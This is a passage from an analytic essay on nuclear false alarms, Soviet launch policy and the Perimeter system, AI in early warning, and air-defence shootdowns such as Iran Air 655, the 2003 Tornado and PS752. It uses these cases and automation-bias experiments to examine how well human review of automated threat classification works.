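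Podvig thinks the world was safer than the legend suggests, mainly because the Soviet Union did not rely on launch on warning. Its planners considered it in the late 1960s and rejected it, partly because their radars could not detect incoming missiles early enough. They chose to absorb an attack and then retaliate. In peacetime their forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. If an alarm seemed credible, the leaders could send a "preliminary command" that made it possible to transmit a launch order, but the General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally from nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, likewise told the Associated Press that the leadership would have waited for radar confirmation.

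This policy reduces *D*, the harm from wrongly holding back. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15 per cent of mobile missile launchers would survive an American attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. A government that believes this has little to gain by launching early. It can treat an alarm as a reason to prepare, which makes a threat definition that also fits sunlit clouds much less dangerous.

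By the late 1970s, US war plans included an option to launch while under attack. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and later critic of these plans, argued that this option weakened an older safeguard, the requirement to confirm that an attack was in progress or had already happened. During the 1979 false alarm, Brzezinski believed the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. By that estimate, the president might have had to decide before satellite data showed whether the attack was real.

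Russia may have moved closer to the American approach. Its 2020 nuclear doctrine allows it to use nuclear weapons on "receipt of reliable data" that ballistic missiles are attacking Russia or its allies, and a 2024 revision extends this to a massive launch of aircraft and other weapons. The wording does not require the attack to be nuclear. Podvig thinks the statement may be meant mainly to make an attacker uncertain, and that Russia's procedures have probably changed little because its geography has not changed. He expects false alarms to become more dangerous if Russia does adopt launch on warning in practice.

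### Perimeter

A country that plans to absorb an attack has to worry that the attack will kill everyone with the authority to respond. The Soviet answer was Perimeter, a system of command rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch orders directly to missiles in their silos. People often call it the Dead Hand and describe it as a machine that would fire automatically.

In Podvig's more restrained account, the leaders would first have to send the preliminary command. A reserve command post could then order a launch only if it had confirmation of nuclear explosions and had established that both the political leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone. In the 1980s, Soviet planners discussed a fully automatic mode, to be switched on during a crisis after a warning to the enemy. Documents show that the idea lacked support among the leadership and that the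 system never operated that way. The National Security Archive also describes a few officers in a deep bunker who would launch the rockets, but it reports that Blair was uneasy about giving so few people that power with so much automation.

Perimeter also has a definition of a threat, but it is too strict for sunlight on clouds to meet. Two of its conditions, signs of a nuclear attack and loss of contact with the leaders, are not independent, because an accidental warhead explosion near Moscow might produce both. The explosion would still not meet the definition unless the leaders had already sent the preliminary command, which they would be most likely to do during a crisis. By making retaliation more certain, the system also gave leaders less reason to launch on a warning alone. As of 2026, Russia keeps secret how much of Perimeter it still operates and how much discretion its officers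 have.

### Artificial intelligence in early warning

American warning systems have been partly automatic for decades, so machine learning would take over work that simpler programs already do. It is hard for outsiders to tell how far this has gone. Scharre and Depp (2026) report that putting AI into nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to uses such as planning and intelligence analysis, though some work continues, for instance on protecting nuclear command systems from cyberattack. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), says that AI is already beginning to enter parts of the nuclear enterprise and that governments have only a limited understanding of the risks. Both can be true, because software that sorts intelligence may shape a warning without being part of a launch system, and promises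 to keep people in control of launches do not cover such software.

The case for using AI is that it could reduce false alarms. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, gives the example of software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile, so that operators see fewer false tracks. Other programs might compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of earlier launches, or detect unusual sensor behaviour. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss.

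Some of this would probably have helped with the historical alarms. A program that looked for odd equipment behaviour would easily have caught the fault in June 1980, when the number of missiles displayed jumped from 2 to 200 and differed between command posts. It might also have recognised the 1983 signal as sunlight if its examples had included bright clouds seen from the same angle. But that alarm came less than a year after the satellites formally entered service, and Forden thinks it may have been the first time this alignment occurred. The Norwegian rocket's speed, shape and altitude were part of the problem, and the program would have needed the letter from Norway.

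Learning from examples is also difficult because no country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack. Developers can collect plenty of test flights and space launches, but they have to imagine the attacks, as the people who wrote the 1979 test data did. A program that learned to recognise simulated attacks very well could still raise a false alarm if simulated data reached the live system by mistake.

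Suppose an AI check did work well, passing 99 per cent of real attacks and only 10 per cent of false alarms. Adding it to the invented system from the start of this section would raise the chance that a surviving alarm was real from about 9 per cent to about 50 per cent. That would be a large improvement, but not enough to justify a launch. The figure also assumes that the check's mistakes are independent of the original system's. A check trained on that system's labels would tend to mistake the same harmless events for attacks.

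Agahi warns that detecting a launch is easier than judging whether it is a genuine threat, which depends on political and military context that the software may lack. Podvig worries about whether officers could check such a judgment by telephone. In June 1980 Strategic Air Command could ask NORAD what the sensors showed, because the sensor data existed separately from the faulty numbers on the screen. If a complex program had produced the assessment, NORAD's officers might not have known how it reached its answer, and a call to them might not have settled whether the threat was real. An AI check is therefore most useful when officers can still see the raw data beside it.

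The time officers have to decide matters as much as the information they can see. The Nuclear Threat Initiative fears that AI could shorten that time until people have to rely on AI to keep up. Faster analysis would make a false alarm less dangerous if a government used it to give officers more time for checking. If the government used it to launch sooner, officers would lose the minutes in which their predecessors found out that no attack was coming.

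## What air-defence shootdowns show about human review

The officers who rejected the nuclear false alarms had several minutes and could check the alarms against other sensors. Air-defence crews often have less time and only one screen, and they have shot down airliners and friendly jets. Inquiries into these mistakes compare what the sensors recorded with how people interpreted it. This makes the inquiries good evidence on whether human review, in which a person checks an individual case and can stop the response, supplies the judgement that a threat definition lacks.

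### Two commanders and two airliners

In 1982 Admiral Sandy Woodward was leading a British fleet in the Falklands War when an aircraft approached on an intercept course. Its flight looked hostile, and both the law and his rules of engagement, the orders governing when a force may shoot, allowed him to fire. He did not fire, and the aircraft turned out to be a Brazilian airliner flying from Durban to Rio de Janeiro, as David Whetham and Kenneth Payne recount on Defence-in-Depth, a King's College London blog.

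Argentina had been shadowing the fleet with a Boeing 707, a type of airliner, so radar could hardly have distinguished it from a civilian flight. By his own later account, Woodward became suspicious and asked whether an airline route crossed the area. His staff needed only a map, not a better sensor, to find that the aircraft's track fitted a line between the two cities.

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that fighter jets also used. The ship shot it down seven minutes later, killing all 290 people on board. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructed those minutes from the data tapes of the ship's Aegis system, which combines radar, computers and missiles.

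The radar tracked the airliner accurately from 47 nautical miles away. It showed one aircraft climbing steadily inside a civilian air corridor and transmitting a type of code that civilian aircraft use, although military aircraft can use it too. Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft, so people had to.

The crew of the USS Vincennes started from a very broad definition of a threat. As the airliner crossed the coast, an operator followed a standing instruction and labelled it "unknown-assumed enemy". Another operator then checked for a military code. He had selected the airliner on his display, but for almost 90 seconds his equipment kept receiving signals from the area around the airport, and it may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The code matched one that Iranian F-14 fighters used, so he announced an F-14. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial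 aircraft, and Captain Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard.

The ship radioed repeated warnings and got no answer. The crew took the silence as a sign of hostility, but silence is only a proxy for hostile intent. The airliner's pilot was busy with the climb and air traffic control, and was probably not listening to the distress frequency.

When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, crew members began to report that it was descending. When the ship fired its missiles, the aircraft was at 12,950 feet and still climbing, with a speed of 385 knots. The ship's report afterwards put it at 7,800 feet and descending, with a speed of 445 knots. The airliner did not descend through 7,800 feet until 33 seconds after the first missile hit it. The large displays in front of the captain could not show altitude. The officer advising him on air threats had the correct altitude on his console but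 didn't check it.

Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. One of his guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so sharply that equipment fell over in the control room.

### Why the crew saw a descent

Navy medical specialists, and later Arkin, thought stress may have led the man who kept reporting a descent to fit the data to his belief that a fighter was attacking. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives a different explanation. The computer had changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and given the old number to a distant US Navy jet. When Rogers asked about 4474, he got an answer that was correct for the Navy jet, which was descending at 450 knots.

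The inquiry found that no second aircraft had shared the number 4131, but someone could still have asked about the airliner's old number, 4474, which Aegis had reused for a distant jet. The inquiry's timeline shows an operator calling up 4474 about two minutes before the launch, when the jet was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. The crew's figure of 445 knots is much closer to this than to the airliner's real speed, so a mix-up remains plausible, at least for the speed. If it happened, Aegis tracked both aircraft correctly and still helped to mislead the captain, who did not know that the number had been reused.

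The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the error mattered. The investigating admiral wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. General Crist, who endorsed his report, thought the last false report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought neither the altitude nor the F-14 label was decisive. He argued that without them the aircraft would still have been an assumed enemy heading for the ship, and that Rogers, who never received proof to the contrary, could suspect it.

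If Crowe was right, the crew could have read every screen correctly and still killed the passengers, because the airliner had to prove it was harmless and had no way to do so. The case also supports automation less than it first appears to, because Aegis measured the altitude correctly but had no better definition of a threat than the crew did. A program written to fire on any unidentified aircraft that came from that airfield, flew towards the ship and did not respond to warnings would have fired too.

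The captain of the Sides, an American frigate nearby, correctly judged the aircraft harmless. He considered how close it would pass to his ship, what an F-14 could do to a ship, the lack of radar emissions and what earlier flights had done. His decision was easier because the aircraft was not heading for him. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he did not pass on his judgment because he assumed that the Vincennes, with its Aegis radar, had better information than he did.

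### The Patriot and the jet that looked like a missile

The closest real case to the invented warship and its friendly jet is the Tornado that an American Patriot battery shot down in 2003, killing both airmen. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, the jet was returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March when the battery wrongly identified it as an Iraqi anti-radiation (radar-seeking) missile.

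The Patriot's computer classified objects by features such as speed, altitude and angle of descent. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered missiles from around the world, although the crew needed to worry only about those Iraq had. Like an anti-radiation missile, a jet coming in to land near the battery can fly fast, downwards and towards the radar.

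The Patriot crew checked the aircraft by sending it an electronic query, but received no answer. According to FlightGlobal (2004), investigators suspected that the Tornado's equipment had lost power while appearing to its own crew to work normally. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The Cove gives three minutes between the classification and the jet's destruction, but the figures need not conflict, because the longer one includes the missile's flight.

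FlightGlobal says the battery was in autonomous mode and links this to its communications equipment. "Autonomous" seems to mean that the crew were working without the wider network but still controlled firing. A young lieutenant fresh from training made the decision. The lieutenant had to act on a missile symbol and a failed reply, when a radar unit might be about to explode, and had no independent way of learning that a Tornado was due.

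The American and British investigations emphasized different causes. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed their procedures, and that it attributed the misidentification to the jet's failed equipment. The British board agreed that the equipment had failed, but Caplin (2004), the minister who reported its findings to Parliament, also listed the wide classification criteria and rules of engagement that were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft. The British account is more useful for preventing another loss, because equipment will fail again and the criteria and rules should protect a friendly aircraft when it does.

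Three days later a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, and the pilot fired on the battery, destroying its equipment. On 2 April Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F-18. The two shootdowns made up 18 per cent of the Patriot's engagements in that campaign, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. With only 11 engagements, chance alone means the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 52 per cent. The 18 per cent figure also leaves out friendly aircraft that flew past without being attacked.

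MIT Technology Review reports that the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, found that the Patriot's operating procedure was "largely automatic" and that operators had learned to trust the software. That approach suited heavy missile attacks, which the Iraqis did not launch. The Army blamed 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles, during which some of the skills needed to track other aircraft had "atrophied", according to a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

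The board wanted operators to have a greater role in choosing targets, according to SpaceNews. But a more active operator would have done little to help the Tornado's crew, because they would still have had one minute and the same symbol on the screen. After the losses, the Army tried requiring Patriot crews to get specific permission from Air Force controllers before firing. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on the Patriot for many years, said this "took Patriot out of the fight", because a ballistic missile arrives too soon for a crew to ask permission.

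### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian Tor-M1, a vehicle that carries its own radar and missiles, shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just left Tehran. All 176 people on board died. Iran had attacked bases housing American troops a few hours earlier and expected retaliation.

Bode and Watts (2021) used press reports to reconstruct the night in *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence operators. An Iranian commander said that the air-defence network had repeatedly warned the crew of approaching cruise missiles, and that the operator mistook the airliner for one. By his account, the operator tried to get approval, could not reach his superiors, and had about ten seconds to decide. This account may be unreliable, because the commander had an interest in blaming one man.

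Iran's accident investigators later added that the crew had moved the vehicle and failed to realign it, which left its bearings wrong by more than 100 degrees. This error in the sensor data made the aircraft appear to come from the wrong direction, but its height, speed and busy civilian route still indicated that it was an airliner.

It is unclear whether the Tor was in automatic mode. Justin Bronk, an air-power analyst, told Bode and Watts that an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software would not have confused them, which suggests that people were choosing the targets. If so, the crew's definition of a threat was worse than the software's, because after so many warnings almost anything on the screen could count as a cruise missile. Requiring approval did not protect the airliner either, because the operator fired when nobody answered.

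### Two cases from December 2024

On 22 December 2024 the American cruiser Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 that was returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman over the Red Sea. Both airmen ejected and survived. The US Navy's investigation, released a year later, found that the ship had mistaken friendly jets for anti-ship missiles, and that the captain's decision was wrong given all the information available to him. The Gettysburg, like the Vincennes, used Aegis, so 36 years of improvements had not solved the problem of getting correct data to the person who decides.

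Three days later an Azerbaijan Airlines jet crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board, after something damaged it near the Russian city of Grozny during a Ukrainian drone attack. Kazakhstan's preliminary report described damage from outside objects without naming a weapon. In October 2025 President Putin said that Russian air-defence missiles had exploded close to the aircraft. Neither statement explains what the missile crew saw or how long they had to decide, so the crash is another mistake but provides little evidence about how well human review works.

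### Who knew the aircraft was harmless

| Aircraft | Why it looked like a threat | Time to decide | What pointed the other way | Who had that information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian airliner, 1982 | Unknown aircraft on an intercept course | Not stated | Its track fitted an airline route | The commander, because he asked |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Unidentified, inbound and silent; reported as an F-14 | 3 minutes 40 seconds | It was climbing in a civilian corridor | Operators on both ships, but not the captain |
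| Tornado, 2003 | Matched broad missile criteria; no friendly reply | About 1 minute | A friendly jet was due back at its base | Probably people outside the battery |
| Ukraine International 752, 2020 | Appeared during warnings of cruise missiles | About 10 seconds | Its height, speed and route | Air traffic control, and partly the crew |

In each of the three shootdowns, someone had, or could easily have found, information that could have saved the aircraft. More time would have helped only if it had allowed that information to reach the person with the power to fire. Rogers had far longer to decide than the Tor operator and made the same kind of mistake.

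### What automation leaves the operator to do

Bode and Watts argue that these accidents are symptoms of a long-term change in the operator's role. They catalogued 28 air-defence systems from nine producers and found that successive software updates had moved people from controlling the weapon to supervising it. Several close-range systems can go from detecting a target to firing in about six seconds. The operator keeps a formal veto, but Bode and Watts call such control "meaningless" because they doubt that anyone can think about a target in that time.

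Operators who supervise an automated air-defence system have almost nothing to do for hours, which makes it difficult to stay alert. When the system reports a target, they must decide within seconds whether this is one of the rare cases in which it is wrong. To do that they need to understand how the software classifies objects, but they get little practice at classifying objects themselves. Hawley thought the American legal requirement for a human decision before lethal fire could in practice mean little more than having "a warm body" at the controls.

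The argument is convincing for the Patriot, where the crew accepted a classification they had few means of questioning. It is weaker for the Vincennes, whose crew were very active and ignored correct data. Bode and Watts attribute the confusion to the complexity of working with Aegis, and the reused track number partly supports this. They chose their cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases cannot show how often the human veto works. Their catalogue relies partly on manufacturers' publicity, which may exaggerate how automatic a system is.

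### Experiments on automation bias

Researchers can use experiments to count the cases that accident reports miss. In 1999 Linda Skitka and two colleagues tested 80 students on a simulated flight task. Half had only gauges, and the other half also had a computer that warned them when something needed attention. The researchers told the students that the gauges, unlike the computer, were always right.

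On a few occasions the computer failed to give a necessary warning. Students who had the computer responded correctly to 59 per cent of these events, while students who had only the gauges responded correctly to 97 per cent. On other occasions the computer recommended an action that the gauges showed to be wrong, and students followed the recommendation about 65 per cent of the time. Having correct gauges in plain view therefore gave little protection, because students with the computer checked them less often.

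Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a much larger experiment, published in 2024, on a task closer to air defence. About 9,000 adults in nine countries had to say whether an aircraft was their own side's or an enemy's, and some then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew the least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. A short course that teaches operators what a system can do, but not how it fails, might therefore make over-reliance worse.

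Neither experiment tested trained crews under fire, and no lives depended on the answers. Soldiers might be more careful than students, or fear might make them more willing to accept a machine's warning. The results do show that automation bias appears even when people have been told about the machine's limits and have the time and information to correct its errors.

### Targets recommended by AI

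Decision-support systems rely entirely on human review. Little has been publicly confirmed about how armies are using such software in 2026. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that American forces fighting Iran were using AI tools to sift data and that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot. His statement did not include how many targets the software proposed, how long people spent reviewing each one or how many they rejected.

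In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* (Article 36, 27 March 2026), Guyot and Moyes called on states to stop using AI-driven systems as a basis for target recommendations until there are international rules. They said the rules should stop these systems from being the primary basis for decisions to kill, make states disclose which targeting functions they use, and let people keep their personal data out of the systems. They say the pattern so far has been more attacks with "scant human evaluation", but give no figures.

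Supporters reply that such software can also help planners find civilians, but a tool that makes each attack more careful can still make many more attacks possible. A halt would remove the danger of hurried approval, along with any protection the software offers. It would also have to define carefully which systems it covers. A Patriot in semi-automatic mode classifies an object and leaves the firing decision to a person. That classification is in effect a recommendation, although few people would want to switch the system off during a missile attack.

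### When review is more than a formality

Independent information matters most in human review. Suppose software recommends 100 targets and ten are wrong. A reviewer who sees only what the software saw, and rejects one in five on instinct, will on average remove 18 good targets and two bad ones. Eight of the remaining 80 are wrong, so the error rate is still 10 per cent. A reviewer with a separate source, such as flight schedules, might reject eight of the ten bad targets and nine of the 90 good ones. Only two of the remaining 83 would then be wrong, or about 2.4 per cent.

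She needs enough time to use that source, and some questions take longer to answer than others. Woodward's staff had to draw a line on a chart, whereas the Tor operator had ten seconds to get through on a blocked channel. If a weapon leaves no time for this check, people have to supply the information in advance, as C-RAM's operators do with flight paths.

A reviewer's authority to refuse depends partly on the rules and partly on what happens to people who use it. Woodward was in command, and he had permission to fire but no obligation to. A lieutenant who holds fire on a symbol that means "missile" may lose the battery and everyone in it. The default also matters a great deal. If the crew must fire unless somebody proves that the aircraft is harmless, as Crowe's reasoning implied, doubt does not protect the passengers. An order to hold fire when headquarters does not answer might have saved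 Flight 752, but it would also let a real cruise missile through whenever an enemy jammed the radio.

Training helps if it includes the machine's mistakes. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes the work of Arthur Holland Michel, a UN researcher who warns that soldiers acting on a faulty assessment may not know it is faulty and may not have time to check it. If tests have shown that a camera confuses trees with people, soldiers can watch for that. The Patriot's designers and commanders knew before the war that its classification and friend-or-foe checks were unreliable, but the crews did not get a clear warning. Training can't cover errors that nobody has discovered, so crews also need practice at noticing when something doesn't fit.

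### What evidence would settle the dispute

Whetham and Payne point out that simple rules may beat human experts in most situations, while the few extreme situations, such as Woodward's, matter most. Both claims could be true, but comparing averages would hide the second. Researchers would need to use the same recorded tracks to test the software alone, people alone, and people reviewing the software, and count both missed missiles and harmless aircraft shot down.

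The Department of Defense inquiry made a similar suggestion in 1988, that live missile exercises include drones flying like airliners near simulated enemies. Reviewers would be exercising judgement if they rejected the software's mistakes at a much higher rate than its correct classifications, but their review would be a formality if they approved both at the same rate. Measuring a low error rate would take many mock airliners.

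Armies could also publish how often operators overrule their systems and how often the operators turn out to be right. Aegis recorded enough in 1988 for investigators to reconstruct what operators did at their consoles second by second, so such systems can record operators' decisions even when nobody fires. In exercises, crews who know a test is about airliners will look for airliners, so someone outside the unit would have to choose the harmless objects and keep them secret. Some of these objects should be things that neither the crew nor the software's designers have seen before.
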